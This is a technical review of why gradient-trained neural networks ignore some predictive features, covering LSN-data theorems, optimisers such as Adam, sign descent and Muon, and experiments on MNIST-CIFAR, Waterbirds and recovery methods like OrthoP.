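The proof starts by examining the maxima of G. Suppose a positive unit's gate is closed on some positive example x_j. Adding a little of x_j to the unit's weights w raises w · x on every positive example and does not raise it on any negative one. This cannot lower the average of y ReLU(w · x), and it shortens w, so G is higher once w is rescaled to unit length. At a maximum of G, the gate must therefore be open on every positive example and, by a similar argument, closed on every negative one. The gates of surviving units stay sorted by class from then on, and the network splits into two linear models, each trained on one class.

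Phuong and Lampert trained a network with 100 hidden units on 500 examples in 20 dimensions, using ordinary mini-batch gradient descent instead of gradient flow. All but two singular values of the first-layer weight matrix were practically zero. For most units, the cosine between the input weights and the predicted direction was above 0.9.

Sorting is therefore complete on these data, as it is on LSN data. Whether the network ignores a coordinate depends on whether that coordinate's values cancel within each class. If the positive examples are (1, 2) and (2, 1) and the negative ones are (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), either coordinate alone determines the label, w₊ is (⅓, ⅓), and the network uses both coordinates equally. The three-point example that illustrated the KKT conditions is also orthogonally separable when its linear coordinate is larger than its slab coordinate, but the slab coordinate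 takes both signs within the positive class, and the trained network ignores that coordinate.

Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended the result to more than two classes, using the cross-entropy loss and assuming strictly negative inner products between classes. Under some further conditions on the data and the initial weights, each class again gets one direction, the one with the largest margin for that class. Each unit responds to at most one class, and the weight a class gets is inversely proportional to its margin.

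### From many directions to two in regression

With the squared loss, the number of directions can depend on the sample size. Boursier and Flammarion's *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, in its version of October 2024, considers labels that follow a linear rule plus random noise, y = β · x + noise. A sufficiently wide network could fit the noise in every label. Yet once the sample is large enough for the paper's result on early alignment, about d³ log d examples, gradient flow from small initial weights ends at a much simpler function, whatever the width:

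f(x) = ReLU(β₊ · x) − ReLU(−β₋ · x).

Here β₊ is the ordinary least-squares estimate from the examples with β · x ≥ 0, and β₋ is the estimate from the rest. The two are nearly equal, so the network has two nearly opposite directions and is almost linear.

Training stops in this case because the remaining errors cancel, not because of saturation, since the loss never reaches zero. In a least-squares fit, the errors multiplied by the inputs add up to zero, so the gradient is zero for a unit whose gate is open on exactly one half of the data, however large the errors are. The errors on exceptions to a shortcut can balance in the same way, but here the errors are only noise, and leaving them unfitted improves predictions on new data.

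Small samples allow many more directions. For n mutually perpendicular inputs (which requires n ≤ d), there are on the order of 2^n extremal vectors, or roughly a thousand for ten examples. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that a moderately wide network then keeps on the order of n directions to the end. Once n reaches the order of d log d, or about 460 at d = 100, the extremal vectors come close to those of the full distribution, which are often few. Their proof that the network switches to the simpler solution uses n on the order of d³ log d, or about 4.6 million at d = 100. This is a sufficient condition, so the switch may happen with far fewer examples. The theorem also requires a symmetric distribution in which β · x is never close to zero and the covariance is close to the identity.

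Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied the opposite extreme, with far more input dimensions (d) than examples (n). Their networks have one or two hidden units with fixed output weights and are trained on the squared loss by gradient descent with small finite steps. The labels can take any values that are neither too large nor too close to zero. If the inputs have equal variance in every direction, d must be at least a large constant times n².

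The trained weights are then close, but not identical, to the shortest weights that achieve the lowest possible loss. Lai and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order √(n/d) on the distance between the two. For 100 examples in a million dimensions, √(n/d) is 0.01.

These networks have at most two directions by construction, but each direction combines many examples. When the examples are nearly perpendicular, the shortest weight vector that fits them is close to the sum of y x/‖x‖² over the fitted examples, so each of them contributes.

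### Averaging instead of neglect

The same kind of sum appears in classification when the data form nearly perpendicular clusters. The trained network then uses every available feature, but small perturbations can still make it misclassify inputs.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) consider K clusters with means μ₁, …, μ_K of length √d and a label y_q for each cluster. They assume that the inner products between different means and the noise around each mean are both small enough relative to K. The network has biases, and gradient flow trains both layers on the logistic or exponential loss. The proof covers every KKT point that training could approach, so the result holds for any initialisation from which the loss gets low enough for Lyu and Li's theorem to apply.

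With at least K log² d training examples, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/K) changes the prediction on nearly every example. The same perturbation, with its sign set by the example's label, works for all examples and all networks that training could reach.

A linear classifier illustrates the argument. Let the means be exactly perpendicular, and define

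s = Σ y_q μ_q and f(x) = s · x/d.

At the mean of cluster j, y f(x) is 1. Since ‖s‖² = Kd, subtracting y s/K from the input lowers y f(x) by exactly 1, to zero. This perturbation has length √(Kd)/K = √(d/K), and a slightly longer one in the same direction changes the prediction. It moves the input only a little along each mean, but f responds to all K means, so the small changes add up. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU network, although nonlinear, is sensitive to all K means in a similar way.

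A more robust network exists, with one unit for each cluster. Each unit has output weight y_q, input weights 4μ_q/d and a bias of −2. At the mean of a cluster, its own unit outputs 2 and all the others are off. The input to each ReLU changes by at most 4/√d for each unit of distance, so the prediction cannot change within a distance of √d/2 from the mean. With d = 10,000 and K = 100, the cluster means have length 100 and this distance is 50, compared with 10 for the linear classifier.

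Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analyzed how the weights change during training when the cluster means are exactly perpendicular. They trained only the input weights and biases, using gradient descent on the logistic loss from small initial values. Each unit's weights approach a weighted average of cluster means, with nearly equal coefficients. This happens within a finite number of steps, whereas the KKT argument concerns the limit of infinite training.

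These clusters lack the causes of neglect. Each mean always appears with the same label, so the gradient contributions along it do not cancel within a class. Each example contains only one mean, so a network that ignored a mean would keep a high loss on that cluster. The randomisation test would distinguish this case from neglect, because randomising the component along any one mean would ruin the predictions on its cluster.

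Li and colleagues also proved that a network trained to predict each example's cluster, instead of only its class, learns the individual cluster means, and that the two-class classifier built from it withstands perturbations of order √d. More detailed labels should also help the network learn the slab coordinate on LSN data. If the positive examples with slab values 1 and −1 had different labels, the slab coordinate would no longer average zero in every class, and its contributions to the gradient would not cancel.

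| Data | Loss | Directions learned | Difference from LSN data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSN (Shah and colleagues) | Hinge | Two, both along the linear coordinate | None |
| XOR with ±1 noise (Glasgow) | Logistic | Four | No coordinate sorts the gates by label |
| Tight XOR-like clusters (Tsoy and Konstantinov) | Logistic | Four, under an assumption about late training | No sorting by label, and little cancellation |
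| Orthogonally separable (Phuong and Lampert) | Logistic | One per class | A coordinate with one sign in a class does not cancel |
| Linear rule plus noise, n above about d³ log d (*Simplicity bias and optimization threshold*) | Squared | Two, nearly opposite | The loss never reaches zero |
| Perpendicular clusters (Li and colleagues) | Logistic | Averages of the cluster means | Every feature is necessary, and none cancels |

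## Does another optimiser learn the features that gradient descent ignores?

At the start of training on LSN data with d = 10,000, the gradient on the slab weight is about 0.004 times the gradient on the linear weight. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. An optimiser whose steps did not depend on the gradient's size would move both weights equally far. Adam, the default optimiser for many kinds of network, comes close to this. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that a simplified version of Adam learns a slab-like coordinate that gradient descent ignores.

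### Steps of equal size

Sign descent, the simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so every weight moves by exactly η per step unless its gradient is zero. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the gradient and s of the squared gradient, and subtracts ηm/√s from the weight. If the gradient stays constant, m/√s is 1 or −1. Adam's first step is always a sign descent step, and so is every later step if the averages include only the current gradient.

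On LSN data, the population gradient pushes the slab weight w₂ in the direction of v w₂, where v is the unit's output weight. If v is positive, the push is away from zero. Under sign descent, |w₂| then grows by η per step, as fast as the linear weight, and the unit turns towards (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on the initial sign of w₂. If v is negative, the push is towards zero, but the fixed step overshoots, so w₂ jumps back and forth across zero while the linear weight keeps growing.

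Cancellation and sorting make the slab weight's component of the population gradient small, but never exactly zero. The component therefore keeps its sign, which is the only part of the gradient that sign descent uses.

### Theorems for Gaussian clusters

In Vasudeva and colleagues' Gaussian version of LSN data, every cluster has standard deviation σ. The positive clusters have centres (μ₁, μ) and (μ₁, −μ), and the negative cluster has its centre at (−μ₃, 0), where

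μ₁ = (μ/2)(ω − 1/ω) and μ₃ = (μ/2)(ω + 1/ω).

With this choice, a network without biases can come close to the best possible boundary. At ω = 2, the centres are (0.75μ, ±μ) and (−1.25μ, 0), and the best boundary is approximately the V-shaped line 2x₁ + |x₂| = 0.

The main theorems concern one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with output weights fixed at ±1. They assume two input coordinates, unlimited data and the linear loss −y f(x). As training time goes to infinity:

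- Under gradient flow, with ω ≥ 2 and μ/σ ≥ 0.8, every unit ends up pointing along (1, 0) if its output weight is positive and along (−1, 0) if it is negative.
- Under sign descent from vanishingly small weights, with ω ≥ 2 and 0.8 ≤ μ/σ ≤ 1.5, positive units end up along (1, 1)/√2 or (1, −1)/√2, and negative units along (−1, 0). The exceptions are positive units that start exactly on the horizontal axis, which stay there.

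The gradient flow theorem needs an upper limit on μ/σ, because some units settle on single clusters when there is no noise. The printed proof omits this limit because it uses an inequality for the normal density in the wrong direction. Evaluating the paper's formula for a unit's turning speed at ω = 2 suggests that the theorem holds for μ/σ up to about 5.5.

Adding up the units that sign descent produces gives the boundary 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0. A further theorem shows that this bent boundary makes fewer errors than the straight line x₁ = 0. For clusters with equal spread in both directions, the theorem requires 2 ≤ ω ≤ 12 and μ/σ ≥ 0.8ω, so μ/σ must be at least 1.6. The sign descent theorem limits μ/σ to 1.5, so no data set meets the conditions of both theorems. This gap seems to come from the proofs, since at ω = 2 and μ/σ = 1.5 the bent boundary still makes fewer errors, misclassifying about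 6% of examples compared with about 8% for the straight line.

Adam's advantage is much smaller when the clusters are well separated. In a simulation with μ = 0.3, σ = 0.1 and ω = 2, its accuracy was 0.55 percentage points higher than gradient descent's. This matches the difference between the error rates of the two idealised boundaries, which are 0.62% for the straight line and 0.07% for the bent one. With 5,000 training examples, the logistic loss and a somewhat different spread, the gain was 0.32 points. Across the other settings that Vasudeva and colleagues report, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

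### Clusters without noise

Vasudeva and colleagues also analyse the case σ = 0, where each cluster is a single point. Even plain gradient descent then leaves some units pointing at single clusters, as it does on LSN data without noise coordinates. At ω = 2, the positive points (0.75μ, μ) and (0.75μ, −μ) have a negative inner product, so a positive unit that starts open on only one of them and closed on the negative point never opens on the other.

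Sign descent doubles the number of such units. Suppose a positive unit starts open on (0.75μ, μ) and on the negative point. Both points increase its linear weight, so its first gradient descent step points along (3.25, 1). The unit is then open on both positive points, and all later steps point along (1, 0). Sign descent changes the first step to (1, 1), which leaves the unit closed on the other positive point, (0.75μ, −μ).

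The table gives the shares of units in an infinitely wide network at ω = 2 and the boundary you get by adding them up. The best boundary is x₁ = −|x₂|/2.

| | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Units along (−1, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Units along (1, 0) | 35% | 20% |
| Units favouring one positive cluster | 15%, along (0.6, ±0.8) | 30%, along (1, ±1)/√2 |
| Boundary | x₁ = −\|x₂\|/18 | x₁ = −\|x₂\|/4.4 |

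The theorem requires small initial weights and ω between about 1.47 and 2.41. It also covers Adam with very long running averages. In that case, half of the units that favour one cluster point along (s, ±1) instead, with s between 0.72 and 1. The theorems for noisy clusters do not cover Adam with running averages.

### Noise coordinates and small batches

The theorems leave out the noise coordinates of LSN data, which slow sign descent. The gradient of a noise weight is almost entirely sampling error, but sign descent still moves the weight by a full step. At d = 10,000, the first step from tiny weights changes the linear weight by η and the length of the noise weight vector by about 100η. With fresh batches, the noise steps partly cancel, and after t steps the ratio of the linear weight to the length of the noise weight vector is about √(t/d). Sign descent needs about 25d steps, or 250,000,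 to reach a ratio of 5, at which the gates are almost perfectly sorted by class, while gradient descent needs one step with the large batches of Shah and colleagues' theorem.

Vasudeva and colleagues ran experiments with 100 coordinates but gave the noise coordinates a standard deviation of only 0.01, so even large weights on them hardly affect the gates.

Sampling error also weakens the effect on the slab weight. If a gradient has mean g and its sampling error has standard deviation e, the average sign descent step is η(2Φ(g/e) − 1). For a typical slab weight at d = 10,000, g is 0.002|v| at the start, and a batch of n examples gives e = 0.5|v|/√n. With 100 examples per batch, the sign is wrong almost half the time, so the average step is only about 3% of η. An average step of 95% of η would require about 250,000 examples per batch. The linear weight takes full steps at both batch sizes.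 Consistent with this, Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam's boundary was less bent with batches of 50 than with the full data set, though still more bent than gradient descent's.

### Adam on images and Boolean data

For a test on images, Vasudeva and colleagues added a small coloured patch to handwritten digits. Zeros had a red patch, and ones and twos had a green one. They trained networks with one hidden layer and then swapped the colours at test time. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) classified 66.6% of these images correctly, and the one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly. The SGD network made the same prediction as a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network. Both networks did better than chance with the wrong patch, so neither had ignored the digits.

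The MNIST-CIFAR data are harder. Each image has a digit, 0 or 1, above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determines the label, and the digit agrees with the label in 95% of the training images used for the results below. Vasudeva and colleagues report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of digit and photograph. They measure it in three ways: on the original images, with the digit blacked out (core-only), and after retraining the network's last layer on data where the four combinations are equally common (decoded).

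| Network and optimiser | Original | Core-only | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 0.8% | 1.7% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 14.2% | 20.6% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-34, SGD | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| ResNet-34, Adam | 9.6% | 18.3% | 82.7% |

Adam made more information about the photographs available in the last hidden layer, but the trained networks still classified most images by the digit when the digit and the photograph disagreed. When the digit agreed with the label 99% of the time, original accuracy was at most 0.2% with either optimiser.

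Adam had a larger advantage on Boolean data with 50 coordinates of ±1. A complex function of eight coordinates determined the label, and another coordinate matched the label 90% of the time. SGD reached 89.6% test accuracy, about what that single coordinate alone would give, while Adam reached 97.9%. Vasudeva and colleagues then retrained the last layer to predict each feature. For SGD, the correlation was 0.51 with the complex feature and 0.78 with the simple one. For Adam, it was 0.87 and 0.36. Adam learned the simple feature early and then lost much of it. With a different random initialisation, the accuracies were much closer, at 95.6% for SGD and 97.3% for Adam.

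Results with pretrained networks were mixed. On two photograph benchmarks, Adam's gains over SGD in worst-group accuracy were within the variation between runs (73.4% against 72.0% on one, 68.2% against 67.6% on the other). On two text benchmarks, Adam gained 13 and 26 points. Where it gained 26, SGD's average accuracy was also 11 points lower than Adam's, so some of that gain may be due to SGD training the network poorly.

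### Muon and spectral descent

Muon, a newer optimiser that developers have used for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, treats each weight matrix as a whole, whereas Adam treats each weight separately. The gradient matrix has a singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ, which is a sum of perpendicular directions whose strengths are the diagonal entries of Σ. Muon approximately replaces G with UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but gives them all strength 1, and it also uses momentum. Spectral descent is an idealised version of Muon that computes UVᵀ exactly and has no momentum.

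Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, solved the dynamics of spectral descent for linear networks of any depth. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, give a version that is easy to compare with gradient descent. They consider a network with two layers of weights and no ReLU, trained on the squared loss from tiny, suitably aligned weights. The inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. If the data contain a component of strength s, and the network has learned an amount c(t) of it, then

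- under gradient flow, dc/dt = 2c(s − c), and
- under the continuous version of spectral descent, c(t) = min(t², s).

If two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.0001, gradient flow has learned less than 0.5% of the weaker one by the time it has learned 99% of the stronger one. Spectral descent learns both at the same speed, so at t = 1 it has learned all of the weaker one and a quarter of the stronger one.

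Spectral descent and gradient descent reach the same solution in these linear models, so spectral descent only helps if training stops early. On data with classes of unequal size, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues prove that spectral descent's advantage on the rarest class grows at least linearly with time until it has fitted that class. In their experiment on digits whose colour matched the label 99% of the time, Muon's lead on the mismatched digits was also largest early in training. On MNIST-CIFAR images, Muon beat SGD throughout, but Adam eventually caught up with Muon.

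Dragutinović and colleagues proved a similar contrast for linear attention, a simplified part of a transformer. Gradient flow learns the attention heads one at a time, while spectral descent learns them together. Dragutinović and colleagues leave ReLU networks for future work, so no theorem here shows that spectral descent would learn the slab coordinate on LSN data. The slab coordinate could not help a linear network, because it has no linear correlation with the label.

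Small batches partly restore the ordering. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) analyses spectral descent in linear networks with random gradient noise. As with sign descent, noise makes the average step depend on the size of the gradient. When the noise is large, the equation for two layers becomes dc/dt = √c(s − c), up to a change in the speed of time. In the example with strengths 4 and 1, the network has learned about 17% of the weaker component by the time it has learned half of the stronger one, compared with 0.1% for gradient flow and 100% for spectral descent without noise. The proof assumes Gaussian noise whose variance is proportional to the loss. In experiments with image and language models, smaller batches gave representations with fewer important directions.

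With exact steps, spectral descent on separable data maximises a margin defined by the largest singular value of the weights. Practical Muon only approximates these steps, and *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) shows that it can lose this bias as a result. In the proof, each Muon update is a gradient descent step plus a perturbation. The perturbations have a finite total, so Muon's weights stay within a bounded distance of those from gradient descent.

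### When learning features one by one helps

Losing the preference for strong components sometimes lowers accuracy. Dragutinović and colleagues trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position revealed the label. Throughout training, they tested each network on digits without the pixel and recorded its best accuracy. When the pixel was dim, SGD did better than Muon and Adam, because the digit was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and did worse. Brightness doesn't change the pixel's simplicity as measured by Shah and colleagues' piece count, so strength and simplicity are separate reasons for learning a feature first.

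Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, also found that the better optimiser depends on the task. Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, on a small language model, but AdamW reached the lower loss on a small image transformer. They suggest that Muon helps when many directions in the weight matrices need to stay active.

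A second experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues shows how learning everything at once can prevent a network from finding a shared rule. A linear network had to translate from seven input formats into seven output formats through one shared layer, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD found a solution of rank about 4, the lowest rank that could solve the task, and this solution also worked on the unseen pairings. Spectral descent fitted the training pairings equally well, but its solution had a higher rank and failed on the unseen ones.

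Dragutinović and colleagues found the same contrast in a small transformer that continued sequences of numbers around a cycle of eight. The training sequences moved by 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3 places at a time. SGD also learned to predict sequences that moved by −2, while Muon and Adam did not. SGD's advantage disappeared when they switched to the cross-entropy loss, normalised the activations or added the fully connected layers that transformers normally have. Forcing AdamW to activate the weights gradually, one head at a time, helped it learn the unseen sequences, though the result varied greatly with the step size.

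## Do experiments bear the theory out, and can ignored features be recovered?

The theorem on LSN data guarantees neglect only in dimensions far beyond those of any real data set, so experiments are needed to test whether ordinary networks behave the same way. Shah and colleagues ran their main tests on two kinds of synthetic data with 50 coordinates. In the first, one coordinate is linear and the other 49 are 5-slabs. In the second, one is a 5-slab and the rest are 7-slabs. Each coordinate alone determines the label. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, with a step size of 0.1 and batches of 256, for at most 500 passes over the data.

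They then randomised either the simplest coordinate or all the others, and measured how well the outputs still ranked positive examples above negative ones. They used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

AUC can detect when a network makes mild use of a feature, even if accuracy does not. In the four-example illustration, randomising x₁ reduces the accuracy of both networks A and C to 50%. But A's AUC falls to 0.5, while C's falls only to about 0.83 because the slab still shifts C's outputs.

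| Network | Data | AUC, simplest feature randomised | AUC, all others randomised | Difference from the theorem's setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 100 units | Linear and 49 5-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 | Closest match |
| One hidden layer, 2,000 units | Linear and 249 slabs | 0.5 | 1.0 | Closest match |
| Two hidden layers | Linear and 49 5-slabs | 0.49 | 1.00 | Depth |
| Convolutional and recurrent | Linear and 49 5-slabs | 0.50–0.51 | 1.00 | Architecture |
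| One hidden layer, 100 units | 5-slab and 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 | No linear coordinate |
| Four deep image networks | Digits stacked on photographs | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 | Architecture and data |

Even the experiments closest to the theorem's setting differ from it. Their networks start from ordinary initial weights and train on the same examples many times, and their data contain additional slabs in place of Gaussian noise. The theorem's mechanism should still carry over, because each slab coordinate averages zero within each class and, for any one slab, the other 48 serve as the noise coordinates.

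These slabs are in one respect harder to learn than the three-point slab in LSN data. Shah and colleagues chose the probabilities of the intervals so that each slab coordinate has the same variance in both classes. In LSN data the variances differ, which produces the small initial push on the slab weight. With equal variances that push disappears, and the leading remaining term is proportional to the cube of the weight.

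The same calculation partly explains the result for data without a linear coordinate. The remaining push depends on how much the average of x⁴ differs between the classes. With the default settings, the difference is about 0.11 for a 5-slab and 0.03 for a 7-slab, so a unit with equal weights on the two is pushed nearly four times as strongly towards the 5-slab as towards the 7-slab. The explanation is incomplete because, in most units, at least one of the 49 7-slabs starts with a much larger weight than the 5-slab.

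### Changing the training procedure

Shah and colleagues varied the training procedure on data with one linear coordinate and several 7-slabs. They scaled two standard initialisations by factors from 0.1 to 10, tried dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and varied the weight decay. The AUC stayed close to 0.5 when they randomised the linear coordinate and at 1 when they randomised the slabs. The initialisation result agrees with the earlier calculation for LSN data, in which the network ignores the slab whether its hidden units turn a lot or hardly at all.

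Networks with two hidden layers gave the same result with four activation functions and with Adam or RMSProp, a related optimiser, in place of gradient descent. This seems to conflict with Vasudeva and colleagues' finding that Adam learns a slab-like coordinate. The random rotation of the synthetic data probably explains the difference. Adam takes roughly equal steps in every coordinate, which favours a slab only if the slab has a raw coordinate to itself. After a rotation in 50 dimensions, a step that uses only the signs of the linear feature's gradient still has a cosine of about 0.8 with that feature, and it moves the weight only about a tenth as far along a typical slab direction. Gradient descent behaves the same way before and after a rotation.

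### Digits stacked on photographs

For a test on images, Shah and colleagues built the original MNIST-CIFAR data, in which a zero always appears above a car and a one above a truck. They trained four deep convolutional networks on 50,000 such images. All four classified the images almost perfectly. Replacing the photographs with random ones from the data left the AUC at 1.00, while randomising the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.53. The results were similar when they used different digits, or airplanes and ships instead of cars and trucks.

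The photographs contain plenty of information about the label. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

A second test supports the same conclusion. Shah and colleagues searched for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that flips the prediction on most inputs. For DenseNet121, another of the four networks, 99.3% of this change fell on the digit half of the image. On the synthetic data, more than 99% fell on the simplest coordinate.

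The image experiment does not isolate simplicity as the cause, because the digit is a slightly better predictor than the photograph, and its high contrast may make it a stronger feature as well as a simpler one. The synthetic results are better evidence about simplicity, because every coordinate is a perfect predictor and has a known piece count.

### A small network on pretrained features

Morwani and colleagues used 2,048 image features from a ResNet-50, a deep network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. They kept the ResNet-50 fixed and trained only a network with one hidden layer of 100 units for 20,000 steps. The table gives their rich-regime results after randomising either the leading directions of the first-layer weights or everything perpendicular to them.

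| Data | Leading directions | Accuracy, data intact | Accuracy, the rest randomised | Accuracy, leading directions randomised | Change in output, the rest randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 29% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 34% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% | 39% |

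The Waterbirds dataset contains images of water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. It has about three land birds for every water bird, so random guesses in the same proportions would be right about 62% of the time. The 62.5% in the table is therefore close to chance.

One direction out of 2,048 is enough to keep most of the accuracy on two-class Imagenette. But randomising the other directions changes the outputs by 25% to 39%, so these networks are not invariant in the strict sense that Shah and colleagues use. For comparison, randomising x₂ changes network C's output by 40% on average. Part of the change on real data may come from directions that carry no information about the label.

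The fall in the effective rank of the first-layer weights in the rich regime also fits the theory for infinitely wide networks. If p_i is the i-th squared singular value of the weight matrix divided by the sum of them all, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

A matrix with k equal nonzero singular values has effective rank k, while one whose two nonzero singular values have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 has effective rank 1.4. The effective rank also fell in deeper networks, though less in their early layers.

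These experiments cover only the last stage of learning. The ResNet-50 had already learned to tell ImageNet classes apart, including the ten in Imagenette, so it is not surprising that a few directions of its output separate those ten. The results show that a small network uses few of the features it receives, but they don't show which visual features a network would ignore if it learned from pixels.

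### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting weights. An ensemble could recover an ignored feature if some of its networks learned it.

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on data where all coordinates are 5-slabs, with so few examples that a single network reached only about 75% accuracy. Different networks relied on different coordinates, and ensembles of five and ten networks improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%. They then used data with one noisy linear coordinate and many perfect 7-slabs. The linear coordinate had no information in half of the examples, so a network using only that coordinate could reach at most 75% accuracy. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75%, because every network relied on the linear coordinate and made the same mistakes.

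Averaging networks trained from different random starting weights therefore helps only when those weights determine which feature each network learns. On LSN data, nearly every network learns the same coordinate, so averaging more of them adds almost nothing.

### Adversarial training

Each step of adversarial training searches for small changes to the training examples that raise the loss, then trains the network on the changed examples. A network that depends on one narrow feature should do badly on these examples, so training on them might push it to use other features as well.

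Shah and colleagues tested adversarial training on data with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, where the gaps between the intervals were three times as wide in the 7-slabs. They estimated that a classifier using only the 5-slabs can withstand changes of length up to about 0.30, and one using all 20 coordinates can withstand 0.62. Networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units used only the 5-slabs to become fully robust to changes of up to 0.25. When the training changes were 0.3 or longer, training failed and accuracy was 50%. Adversarial training therefore led the networks to combine several simple features, but never to add the complex ones. Because training failed for changes long enough to require the 7-slabs, the experiment cannot show which features a successfully trained network would have used there.

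They also trained three image networks on MNIST-CIFAR with adversarial changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel. Accuracy on images changed this way rose from almost zero to between 98% and 99%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a poor test of whether adversarial training can recover the photographs. A change of 0.3 leaves a white digit on a black background legible, but it is about ten times the limit researchers usually set for CIFAR photographs, so training against it discourages the network from relying on them.

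The published results of this experiment also appear to contain an error. The table lists "CIFAR10-randomized" accuracies between 49% and 50% for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. By the paper's definition, accuracy at chance after randomising the photographs would mean that the networks depended on them, but the text says that the networks ignore them. For ordinary training, another table in the paper supports the text, since the same three architectures keep an AUC of 1.00 when the photographs are randomised and fall to about 0.5 when the digits are.

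The most likely explanation is that the column is mislabelled and gives accuracy with the digits randomised. If so, the table doesn't contradict the text, but it doesn't fully support it either. As with network C, the figures would show that adversarially trained networks depend on the digits, but not that they ignore the photographs. Shah and colleagues have released code, including a notebook for the MNIST-CIFAR data, so other researchers can repeat the measurement with the photographs randomised.

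### Starting from a network that uses the slabs

Shah and colleagues had more success when they changed the starting weights. They trained a network on 7-slabs alone, then blended its weights with random ones. Next they swapped a slab coordinate the network did not use for a linear one, and trained again.

When the trained network made up at most half of the blend, the final network relied only on the linear coordinate. With a larger share, it still depended on the slabs, but much less than before. Even when training started from the slab network with no random weights mixed in, the final network also used the linear coordinate. Shah and colleagues suggest this happened because the loss was not quite zero at the start, which would have left some gradient for learning the linear coordinate.

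This method requires knowing which feature to remove while training the first network. On synthetic data that is easy, but on photographs one usually has to find the simple feature first.

### Training a second network on what the first ignored

Morwani and colleagues proposed a method, OrthoP, that finds the feature to remove from the weights of a trained network:

1. Train a network in the rich regime.
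2. Find the leading directions of its first-layer weights, and let P be the projection onto them.
3. Remove these directions from every input and train a second network on what remains.
4. Average the outputs of the two networks.

They prove that this works for the infinitely wide networks and the class of data in their Theorem 4.1. The first network's input weights all lie along the linear coordinate x₁, so P is the projection onto that coordinate. Removing it sets x₁ to zero in every example, so the second network can depend only on the other coordinates. These are independent of x₁ once the label is known, so the outputs of the two networks should be uncorrelated within each class.

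Real features were far from this prediction. The next table compares two independently trained networks with two trained by OrthoP. "Unshared mistakes" is the percentage of the more accurate network's mistakes that the other network avoids.

| Data | Accuracy, first network | Accuracy, second network | Unshared mistakes, independent pair | Unshared mistakes, OrthoP pair | Correlation within classes, independent pair | Correlation within classes, OrthoP pair |
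|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 93.4% | 91.4% | 3.9% | 21.2% | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 79.7% | 71.9% | 6.6% | 11.4% | 0.993 | 0.910 |
| Waterbirds | 90.3% | 89.9% | 2.9% | 14.5% | 0.997 | 0.938 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 99.7% | 99.0% | 0% | 5.6% | 0.998 | 0.787 |

The second networks are accurate, so the first networks left useful information unused. But correlations of 0.79 to 0.94 suggest that much of this information concerns the same underlying features. ResNet-50 can represent one visual property in many of its 2,048 features, and removing a single direction does not remove the property.

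MNIST-CIFAR gives the clearest hint of this. The second network reaches 99.0% accuracy, whereas GoogLeNet reached 95.4% from the photographs alone. The second network is therefore probably still using the digit, through directions that the first network did not rely on.

When Morwani and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the pretrained features, the average of an OrthoP pair stayed more accurate than the average of two independently trained networks. They added the noise to the output of ResNet-50, so the result does not show that the pair would be more accurate on noisy or altered photographs.

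Averaging also fails to choose a label when the features disagree. Suppose we average network A with network B, which classifies by the slab alone. When x₂ is randomised, the average is still correct half the time, but its output is exactly zero whenever the two coordinates indicate different labels. A zero output can signal the conflict, but someone still has to decide which feature to trust.

### Networks that use the photographs

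In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a 2026 thesis, Yunis returned to MNIST-CIFAR and trained networks that do use the photographs, with pixels as input. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network in repeated rounds. After each round, Yunis computed the singular value decomposition of every weight matrix and stored its three leading input directions. The next network started from new random weights, and training kept its weights perpendicular to all the stored directions.

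If V contains the stored directions for a layer as columns, the update replaces the gradient G of that layer's weights by

G(I − VVᵀ),

and applies the same projection to the weights themselves. In the first layer, this has the same effect as removing the directions from the input, as OrthoP does. Yunis extended the idea to every layer and to many rounds.

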